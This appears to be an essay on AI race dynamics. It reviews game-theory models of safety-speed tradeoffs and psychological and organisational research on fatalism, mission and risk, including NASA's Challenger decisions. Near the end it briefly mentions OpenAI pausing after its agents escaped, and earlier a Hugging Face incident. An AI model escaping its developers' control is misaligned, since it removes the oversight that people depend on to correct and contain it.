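- **Payoffs.** A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

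Enmity (e) is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe success than its own. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its AI slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s equals µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

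The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

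The model's most surprising result is that teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Once they know everyone's, the leading team sets its safety level at the size of its lead divided by enmity, which is just low enough that catching up isn't worth the risk for the team in second place. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses 60% safety and a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses 20%. By the same rule, a leader who wrongly believed that a rival was close behind would reduce safety unnecessarily. The model does not include that mistake, though, because its teams' information about capabilities is always correct.

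A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the result about the number of teams. It considers firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of those resources on speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

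### How a sense of destiny can make racing pay

In the model's terms, a leader who thinks the future depends on his own company winning has high enmity. This means he thinks a rival's success would be worth much less than his own, even if the rival's AI were perfectly safe, and it doesn't require him to hate anyone.

Suppose a company can be careful or race. If it is careful, it has a 40% chance of winning, and its AI carries a 5% risk of disaster. If it races, it has a 70% chance of winning, but its AI carries a 20% risk. If the rival wins, the risk is 20% in either case. With the same payoffs as before:

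- Care is worth 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − e), which is 0.86 − 0.48e.
- Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × (1 − e), which is 0.80 − 0.24e.

A company should race if e is greater than 0.25, meaning it thinks a rival's success would lose more than a quarter of the value. The total risk of disaster is then 20%. A company that would be nearly as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own should be careful, which lowers the total risk to 14% (2% from its own AI and 12% from the rival's). The technology and the rival are the same in both cases. The threshold comes from invented numbers, but greater enmity strengthens the case for racing whenever racing raises the chance of winning.

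A low opinion of the rival's safety has a similar effect. If the company thinks that the rival's AI would carry a 40% risk instead of 20%, racing seems worthwhile to it at any enmity above zero. If the company is right, racing does no harm overall, because the total risk is 26% whether or not it races. If it is wrong and the rival's risk is really 20%, racing raises the total from 14% to 20%, so an honest mistake can be as dangerous as ambition. The claim that "someone worse" would win therefore needs evidence about the rival's actual safety practices.

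### Whether a worse disaster would stop the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that a race wouldn't slow down no matter how bad the possible disaster was. He models one of two players deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does.

Suppose a system is worth V if it works, works with probability π, costs I to deploy, and does damage D to everyone if it fails. The player who deploys it expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. If the winner takes everything, the other player gets none of the value but still suffers the expected damage, (1 − π)D. The damage appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and the player deploys whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

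For example, let π be 0.8, I be 8 and D be 500. A player afraid of coming second deploys once the system is worth more than 10. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the system is worth more than 135. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper figure to 260 and leaves the lower one at 10, so the region gets larger as the disaster gets worse.

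The damage cancels out only because a player who holds back still suffers it. The payoffs therefore assume that the other player will go ahead, which is the inevitability claim. Tan states this assumption explicitly, describing a race already under way in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

If there is a real chance that the rival will also wait, a worse disaster is again a reason to wait. Suppose V is 100 and both players get nothing if both wait. Deploying is then worth −28. If the rival will wait with probability p, waiting is worth −100 × (1 − p), which is better than deploying once p is above 72%. If D doubles to 1,000, waiting is better once p is above 36%.

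Tan's "saviour premium" is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the rival being certain to deploy at the same level of safety. The premium is the extra value a player sees in going first when it thinks its own system is safer. It equals D multiplied by the difference in the probability of success. If D is 500 and a player thinks its system is ten percentage points safer than its rival's, the premium is 50. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a system that was worth nothing in itself. The more it feared disaster, the more eager it would be to go first, and two rivals can both reason this way.

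One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, giving the player who comes second 40% of the value would raise the threshold for deploying from 10 to 50. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, but OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face incident is some evidence against that.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by letting the players respond to each other over time. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. What happens depends on how dangerous racing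 is:

- **Low danger.** Racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- **Middling danger.** Racing and pacing are both stable.
- **High danger.** Pacing is stable, but racing regardless of circumstances is not.

In one of their examples with middling danger, two evenly matched firms earn about 0.40 each if they both pace forever and 0.34 each if they both race. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead earns slightly more by racing too (0.345) than by pacing (0.340). As in the coordination game above, both firms would gain if both paced, but each would race if it were sure that the other would. Talk of an unstoppable race could therefore do real harm at this level of danger. When the danger is low, firms race regardless of such talk.

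A rival's threat to race can also support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy in which both firms pace, and each will race forever if the other ever stops pacing. A firm that believes its rival will race only in response has a reason to keep pacing, but it loses that reason if it believes the rival will race whatever it does. The two beliefs sound alike, but statements such as Scott Bessent's remark that China won't pause express the second.

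The threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. A firm that can develop a model in secret before deploying it can build a lead before its rival responds. Where racing and pacing are both stable, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only pushes them to take more risks. Firms that meet repeatedly can use the same information to catch a cheat. AI companies watch each other for years, so their situation is closer to the repeated game, although they may face something like a single choice if one of them is about to reach recursive self-improvement.

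An earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, includes trust by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever is very small. It falls with the square of the odds that a firm gives to facing a crazy rival, so if those odds fall by a factor of ten, the chance falls by a factor of about a hundred. But hope can also prolong a race. Even without any crazy types, the longest race in the model occurs if each firm keeps wrongly expecting that its rival is about to stop and leave it ahead.

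Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, applied similar reasoning to two countries that can either pause or race to superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found four possible "worlds". Both countries race in one and pause in another. In a third, which they call Trust, both prefer a mutual pause but each fears the other will exploit it. In the fourth, the country in front pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

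They also found that countries race more readily when they are certain that superintelligence is possible. If so, the claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive would be dangerous even without a prediction about rivals. However, their measure of uncertainty also affects how sure each country is of winning, so the result may show only that countries are more willing to gamble when they think they know who will win.

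### Whether the prize rewards speed

All these models start from payoffs that somebody has chosen, and Katja Grace questions those payoffs. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) points out that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward speed. If chess champions play chess as hard as they can but all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake.

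She compares AI developers to cities that are each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city has poor reason to bring in the largest horse just because other cities are bringing in theirs.

In terms of the first game, Grace doubts that mutual racing is worth 2. Suppose a second uncontrolled AI makes the outcome bad enough that racing against a racer is worth −1, while caution against a racer is still worth 0. The expected value of racing is then 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, which is always one point less than that of caution. A company in this position should be cautious even if it is sure its rival will race.

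Tan's model contains a possible reply. If the soldiers in one horse would destroy every city, a city gains no safety by keeping its own gates shut, provided the other city's horse is certain to go in and a second horse adds no danger. If each horse independently had a 20% chance of holding soldiers, the risk would be 20% with one horse and 36% with two. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an extra AI project adds risk or only changes whose project causes the disaster.

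OpenAI and Anthropic have earned a great deal by being early, so the commercial race is real, and Grace does not prove otherwise. Her argument is strongest for systems that nobody knows how to control. It also matters for diplomacy. People who say they must win a race often conclude that negotiation is hopeless, because they expect incentives to keep everyone else racing. If rivals are racing by mistake, somebody might be able to persuade them to stop.

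### Where the models leave belief out

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates what the others will do. This makes it awkward for studying self-fulfilling prophecies, which begin with a mistaken belief. Armstrong and colleagues can show how much safety a team gives up at a given level of enmity, but not how that enmity arose. When Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both stable, their model does not determine which one real companies would choose. That might depend on speeches, habit or one visible act of restraint.

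Roussel and colleagues come closer to the problem because they say countries act on the cost they perceive, not the real one. They support this with surveys and open letters that suggest people are taking the danger more seriously. But public surveys are weak evidence of what heads of government believe, and in their model no one changes a belief after hearing something.

The models also treat a company or a country as a single decision-maker. In a real company, the chief executive may think the race is avoidable while investors think it isn't. Inevitability talk might then affect the race through recruitment or fundraising without changing the chief executive's beliefs about rivals.

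### Race talk and a race experiment

Researchers worried about race talk before most of the current race began. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the dangers of a race narrative from those of an actual race. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also acknowledged that the language partly reflected real changes, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced national ambitions. Their short conference paper did not measure the effects of race talk.

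In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh later suggested that the danger might grow if AGI, which he noted was still speculative, came to seem imminent. People might then think that there was no room for many winners and that the leader could never be caught. "Beliefs matter," he wrote. In June 2026 a group of British experts made a stronger claim. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

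Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond to rivals in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people recruited online played in pairs as competing companies. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize, but the more often a winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings. For a winner who had always chosen it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

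The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were about as likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest version of that analysis, when a player was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with about 80% higher odds that the player would choose unsafe development in the next round.

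The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The tendency does fit the theory in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a country close behind a bitter rival cuts corners to gamble for the lead.

These findings are consistent with a race in which one unsafe move makes another more likely. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the association may not be causal, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas a disaster with advanced AI would hurt everyone. Most importantly for the question of inevitability, the players were reacting to moves they had seen rather than to anything they had heard about their opponents, and every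 pair received the same race framing.

No experiment seems to have varied the framing of an AI race while keeping the payoffs fixed. A simple one could use the coordination game's payoffs of 4, 2, 3 and 0. Half the players would first read a message from earlier players saying that everyone races in the end. Before choosing, every player would estimate how likely their opponent was to be cautious. If inevitability talk works as the game suggests, the message should lower those estimates and lead to more racing. It should make much less difference to players whose payoff for racing against a cautious opponent is 5.

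## What psychology and organisational research says about fate, mission and risk

A message that everyone races in the end might lower a player's estimate of her rivals, but it might also make her feel less responsible for the result or lead her to like a result she thinks is coming anyway. A leader who feels chosen for a historic task might take risks that would frighten other people. Psychologists and organizational researchers have studied versions of all these effects, but hardly ever in AI developers, and some of their best-known results failed to replicate.

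Many of the studies report an effect size, d (or g, which is almost the same). It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

### Feeling less responsible

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) tested whether doubting free will makes people behave worse. They gave each of 30 students one of two passages by the scientist Francis Crick, one calling free will an illusion and the other about consciousness. The students then did 20 sums on a supposedly faulty computer that showed the answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others (d = 0.88).

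Doing nothing counted as cheating in that experiment, so the passage might only have made students passive. In a second experiment, with 122 students, cheating took some effort. Some of them spent a minute on each of 15 determinist statements, such as one describing people as biological computers. They then marked their own answers to a test, shredded the answer sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. This group took the most money. In a corrected version of the paper, which counts fewer independent observations, the overall difference between the five groups was no longer statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.068), although the direct comparison between the determinism group and the rest still was.

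Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, tried to reproduce these results online with far more people, in three studies of 283, 268 and 982 participants. People who had read arguments against free will claimed 9.5, 9.8 and 9.9 correct answers on average, while the comparison groups claimed 10.3, 10.1 and 10.1. If anything, those who had read the arguments cheated slightly less. The arguments weakened belief in free will only in the largest study, and then only by d = 0.15.

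Schooler himself helped write the most thorough review of this research, *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow et al., 2023), which covered 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it (g = 0.29). In 23 experiments they also seemed to increase antisocial behavior (g = 0.33), but mainly in the small experiments. Small studies are often published only if they find a large effect, and when Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the effect on antisocial behavior fell to zero. The effect on cheating also fell to zero, although they had only eight experiments and warned that the correction is unreliable with so few.

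Earlier researchers reported that people who doubt free will slow down less after making a mistake, which suggests that they correct themselves less. This finding is relevant to safety, but it failed to replicate. The repeat experiment in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* changed people's beliefs about as much as the original had, but did not change how they responded to errors.

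In a laboratory gambling game with 144 students, those who had read texts in favor of free will made the riskiest choices. Schrag, Tremea and colleagues (2016), who report this result in *Pro Free Will Priming Enhances “Risk-Taking” Behavior in the Iowa Gambling Task*, had expected determinist texts to make people take more risks. The texts made no difference in a different game played online by 274 people.

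These experiments also fit the inevitability claim poorly. A developer can be sure that she is free to resign and also sure that her resignation would change nothing. Vohs and Schooler measured belief in fate separately, and their texts did not affect it. In the 13 experiments where Genschow and colleagues could check, belief in fate rose by only 0.13. The research therefore provides very little evidence about fatalism. Reading a text for a few minutes also may not have the effect that years in a company full of believers would.

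Some economists' experiments come much closer to the replaceability argument. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech let people either take money, which meant a mouse would die, or refuse it. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice would die if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share took the money in the groups, where they could tell themselves that somebody else would take it anyway. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment involving charity, and traced much of it to people's beliefs about whether their own choice would make a difference.

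In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found that participants acted more selfishly when someone else could otherwise take the same selfish action, but only if there was no social norm by which people broadly agreed that the action was immoral. Most people would presumably condemn an engineer who knowingly released a system likely to kill someone, but there is no such agreement about working at a company that might build one in five years. If the finding carries over to AI development, people should find it easier to use "someone else would do it" as an excuse for taking part in the race than for skipping a safety test.

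### Feeling protected

People who believe that a higher power protects them may see less danger in a risk. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) reported in *Anticipating divine protection?* that reminders of God made people more willing to take risks that involve no wrongdoing, such as dangerous sports. They said the reminders worked by making the danger seem smaller, and that the effect was stronger in people who saw God as a reliable protector.

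Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, repeated two of these experiments with 1,104 people in total, after consulting two of the original researchers. Participants unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words like "divine" and "spirit", and then said how likely they were to take various risks. One original study found an effect of 0.57 with 61 people. Its replication, with 556 people, found an effect of 0.14, which was not statistically significant. For the other experiment, the original effect was 0.32 and the replication's was −0.11. The old and new results together favored the conclusion of no effect by about 11 to 1. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a public record of replications, also lists a student project that failed to reproduce the original work.

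The idea that thinking about God encourages risk-taking has held up better than the scrambled-word method used to test it. Cindel White, Chloe Dean and Kristin Laurin, one of the original researchers, suspected that scrambled words were too weak a reminder of God. They asked American Christians to describe a risk they were considering in their career, social life or recreation, then told half the participants to think about God's influence over their lives before saying how likely they were to take it. The study had 631 participants, according to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*. Those who had thought about God were more willing to take the risk, with an effect of 0.28, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and fewer than a tenth of participants' guesses about the study's purpose involved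 religion.

This is decent evidence that a belief in protection can affect people's decisions if they have it in mind at the time. But the effect was small, and it was on what people said they would do. York University (2023), where White works, also stressed that the study covered only "morally neutral" risks, so it did not cover decisions that put strangers in danger.

The comparison with AI also depends on what a developer thinks destiny guarantees. Someone who is sure that researchers will solve the remaining problems may feel protected, while someone who thinks humanity is facing a test it could fail has no such guarantee and may feel more exposed. Researchers studying this mechanism in AI companies should therefore ask staff how confident they are of a good outcome, because asking how important they think their work is would mix the two groups.

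### Approving of what seems certain

People also adjust their wishes to their expectations. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies of this effect. The first surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans shortly before the 2000 election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. In the second, 203 students judged possible rises and cuts in their tuition fees. In both studies, people who cared about the outcome rated it as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if it was one they did not want.

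Expecting something to happen can make people like it more, but *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) found that a small doubt can reverse the effect. Confident forecasts of superintelligence may therefore not always make people like the idea more. The researchers told 76 students that experts favored lower speed limits in cities. Some students then read that a lower limit would definitely come into force, and others that it would come into force if officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with students who had read only the experts' view, those facing a certain limit approved of it more and those facing a probable one approved of it less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often, and they were almost equal in size (standardized effects of 0.41 and −0.40).

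The second experiment, with 258 American adults, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when the ban was certain, and more when it was merely likely. Neither effect appeared when the ban applied to India, so participants were not simply inferring from the news that a certain ban must be a good one. The samples were small, several results were only just significant, and no direct replication seems to have been published.

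The two sets of results may differ because of what was at stake. Voters whose candidate loses keep their freedom to act, while a speed limit takes away a freedom that drivers can try to defend. People who expect AI to take their jobs, or their say in how society works, are more like the drivers. If so, telling the public that AI will *probably* transform their lives may increase resistance, which gives a speaker who wants acceptance a reason to claim complete certainty, whatever the evidence.

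Actual change seems to have a further effect. In Laurin (2018), *Inaugurating Rationalization*, all three studies took place outside the laboratory:

- People in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably on the Tuesday after it began than others had on the Tuesday before.
- Smokers in Ontario answered questions before and after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Once it was in force, they reported having done less of their smoking in those places than they had said at first.
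- Americans became more favorable to Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his 2017 inauguration, including those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he performed badly on the day.

Laurin had registered the plan for the third study in advance. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) quotes her description of rationalizing as finding ways of "tricking yourself into thinking it’s not quite so bad". The size of the shift depends on the issue. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the *Roe v. Wade* ruling, while the ruling on same-sex marriage moved opinion less, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*.

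Cognitive dissonance theory, one of the theories behind this work, holds that people change their attitudes to remove conflicts between what they think and what they do. A replication with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories cast doubt on a standard method of testing the theory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Researchers using that method ask people to act against their own beliefs. None of the studies above did this, so their observations about bans and elections could be right even if the theory is wrong.

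The Ontario smokers may be the best guide to what could happen inside an AI company. They accepted the ban and also revised their account of what they had lost because of it. An engineer who once wanted a pause, and who now works somewhere that plainly will not pause, might come to remember never taking the idea very seriously. That would make her more comfortable in her job. These studies don't show whether it would also make her test a model less carefully, because they measured opinions and memories, not conduct that could hurt others.

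### Leaders with a high opinion of themselves

Personality may lead some leaders both to take large risks and to describe their work as historic. The best-known study is *It's All about Me* (2007), in which Chatterjee and Hambrick examined 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Executives rarely fill in personality tests, so Chatterjee and Hambrick inferred narcissism from the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, his prominence in press releases, how often he said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next-highest-paid executive.

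Companies whose leaders scored high changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme and varied more from year to year, but on average they performed neither better nor worse. A shareholder who owns many companies can tolerate such swings because gains at some companies offset losses at others, but the swings would matter much more if one of the losses could be a catastrophe for everyone.

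Critics have attacked these measures of narcissism. Carey and colleagues (2015) compared narcissism scores with the use of words like "I" and "me" in 4,811 people and found practically no connection (a correlation of about 0.02). A publicity department may have chosen a large photograph, and a wide pay gap may show only that the board values the chief executive or fears him. A combined score can still be useful if its other parts are sound, but it may partly measure power, and a powerful leader can change strategy more easily whatever his personality.

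Petrenko and colleagues (2016) avoided some of these problems by having trained raters judge chief executives' narcissism from videos. They found that companies with more narcissistic leaders did more social responsibility work. A leader who craves admiration can apparently get it from good works as well as from acquisitions, so a company's public commitment to humanity is not a sign that its leader is modest.

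Research on hubris, or exaggerated confidence, supports the same conclusion as the research on narcissism. In a study of 106 large acquisitions, Hayward and Hambrick (1997) found that buyers paid higher premiums when their chief executive had recently achieved good results and received flattering press coverage. Li and Tang (2010) surveyed 2,790 chief executives of Chinese manufacturers and compared their ratings of their companies' performance with the actual results. Firms whose chief executives overrated performance took more risks, especially where the executive had more freedom to make decisions.

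Overconfidence is also associated with innovation. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) classed American chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options in their own company that a more cautious person would have cashed in. Their companies were more volatile, but also invested more in research and won more patents. This may be why investors and boards keep choosing such people, and a new industry that depends on bold bets would probably attract even more of them.

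All of these studies are observational. A struggling company may hire a grandiose leader because it wants drastic change, so the leader's character need not have caused the risk. The studies do suggest another reason why destiny talk and risk-taking might appear together, which is that self-regard produces both. If so, persuading a chief executive to drop the grand language would leave the company just as reckless.

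### Sticking with a choice that goes badly

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) started the research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a course of action because it is failing. Staw had 240 business students play executives deciding how to spend a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two.

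Students who had made the first choice themselves, and then heard that it had gone badly, gave the same division an average of about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups averaged between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a decision put in more money to prove that they were right. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed 35 years of research and found that personal responsibility tends to increase escalation, as do the money and time already spent.

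Real organizations behave in similar ways. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that they became more willing to recognize and write off bad loans after senior managers left. The new managers had not approved those loans, so admitting the losses was easier for them. An AI company that changed its leader might reassess a risky project for the same reason.

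Research on escalation of commitment fits poorly with the idea that fatalism makes people reckless. Staw's students escalated when they felt responsible for a choice, and the inevitability claim implies that people are not responsible. A developer who truly believed that her company changed nothing would have less need to justify having joined it. The destiny claim is more likely to cause escalation, because it makes the original decision central to a person's self-image. Someone who left a good job to save the world will find it hard to conclude that her new employer has made things worse.

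### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close the gap. Engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas could damage these seals.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the official records and interviewing people involved for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. She found instead that people had mostly followed the rules, and had gradually changed their idea of what was safe. In outline, this is how it happened:

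1. The design assumed that hot gas would not erode the seals at all. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did.
2. Engineers investigated, calculated that the seal could survive much worse damage, and judged the risk acceptable.
3. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment.
4. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

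Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. No single step looked reckless to the people taking it, and each safe return made the next step easier.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures far below those of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. So not everyone had come to see the danger as normal. But the engineers were now expected to prove that flying was unsafe, and their data on how the seals behaved in the cold were incomplete.

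Vaughan's account has the usual weakness of studies that begin with a disaster. Engineers often accept small departures from a design, and the cases where they turn out to be right are rarely studied. The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 makes the account more convincing. Insulating foam had hit the shuttle's wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work and found the same pattern.

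In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants, who included NASA staff, judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck about as favorably as the manager of one that had succeeded without trouble. In another task, people who knew that earlier missions had come through similar danger unharmed were more willing to risk driving a Mars rover through bad weather, treating the earlier luck as evidence of safety.

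A grand mission played only an indirect part in this. Vaughan put more weight on a launch schedule that everybody took for granted and on how information was scattered across a large organization. But NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would fly often and cheaply, and then had to keep that promise. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Feynman suspected that managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep NASA's funding, but whether or not they believed their figure, they planned flights as though it were true.

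### What a strong mission does to staff

A mission might make employees excuse wrongdoing because the cause is good, and there is some experimental support for this. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people for a short online job and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. About a fifth more workers shirked when told this. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. But the workers had no lasting tie to the employer, and shirking hurt no one else.

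Research on employee loyalty offers a closer comparison. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) asked employees whether they had acted unethically, or would, to help their organization, for example by hiding damaging information from the public. Those who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do so only if they also believed firmly in returning favors. An employee who thinks her company is saving the world, and that she owes it a great deal, may therefore be a greater risk than one who only admires it.

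Other research suggests that a sense of mission can increase care. For *The Call of the Wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed staff at 157 zoos. Zookeepers who felt called to their work sacrificed more pay and free time for it, and saw it as a moral duty. They also held their zoos to a higher standard and were quicker to suspect that managers were neglecting the animals. Such employees are easy to exploit, but they may also be the most likely to resist managers who cut corners. The researchers who resigned from AI companies over safety seem similar to these zookeepers.

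An organization can also make safety part of its mission. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, which land jets on a short, crowded deck and have surprisingly few serious accidents. They reported that everyone on deck, even the most junior sailor, had a duty to stop operations if they saw something dangerous. The crew cared deeply about the work, and the Navy had turned that commitment into a habit of looking for hazards.

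Aircraft carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times, and their mistakes are usually obvious within seconds. Developers of new technology lack these advantages. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) showed that good accident records can mislead. Sagan uncovered a series of dangerous incidents involving American nuclear weapons, in organizations that had every reason to be careful and a reputation for care. Some of these organizations had kept evidence of their failures from people who could have learned from it.

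The content of the mission seems to matter more than how strongly staff believe in it. Staff who think their task is to prevent an accident have a reason to report bad news. If they think their task is to beat competitors, the same news threatens the mission, and the most devoted staff may be the most tempted to explain it away.

### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

These experiments tested students, so they could underestimate or overestimate the effects on AI developers. The students read a text for a few minutes, while a researcher may spend years among colleagues who think superintelligence is coming. However, people who already think AI is inevitable, or who are unusually comfortable with risk, are more likely to apply to AI companies, so employees may have held these attitudes before they joined. Developers also argue about these questions constantly, and may be harder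 to sway than a student who has never thought about them.

Ordinary firms are a better match for AI companies, particularly the computer companies that Chatterjee and Hambrick studied. But that research mostly covers risks taken on acquisitions and research budgets. A leader who overpays for a company may still be strict about safety, and the reverse is also possible. The studies are therefore a better guide to how boldly AI companies will invest than to how carefully they will test.

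Unlike the others, NASA resembles an AI company in that its staff had to decide repeatedly whether a powerful and poorly understood machine was safe enough to use. Commercial pressure on AI companies may be worse, because the shuttle had no direct competitor waiting to launch first. NASA's engineers could also take a recovered booster apart and measure the damage, while a model that behaves well in tests may have a hidden fault that nobody knows how to look for. On the other hand, AI companies can often withdraw a model after a problem appears, and OpenAI's partial pause after its agents escaped shows that companies sometimes act on warnings.

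Of the mechanisms that could connect belief to danger, losing belief in free will has the weakest support, and only one good experiment supports the feeling of protection. There is better evidence that people come to approve of what they cannot change, but it covers only their opinions. The experiments on mice and selfish choices are the most relevant to the inevitability claim, because they changed whether people thought their own refusal would matter and measured what they then did with real money. However, they cover only a single decision by strangers, with no career or reputation at stake.

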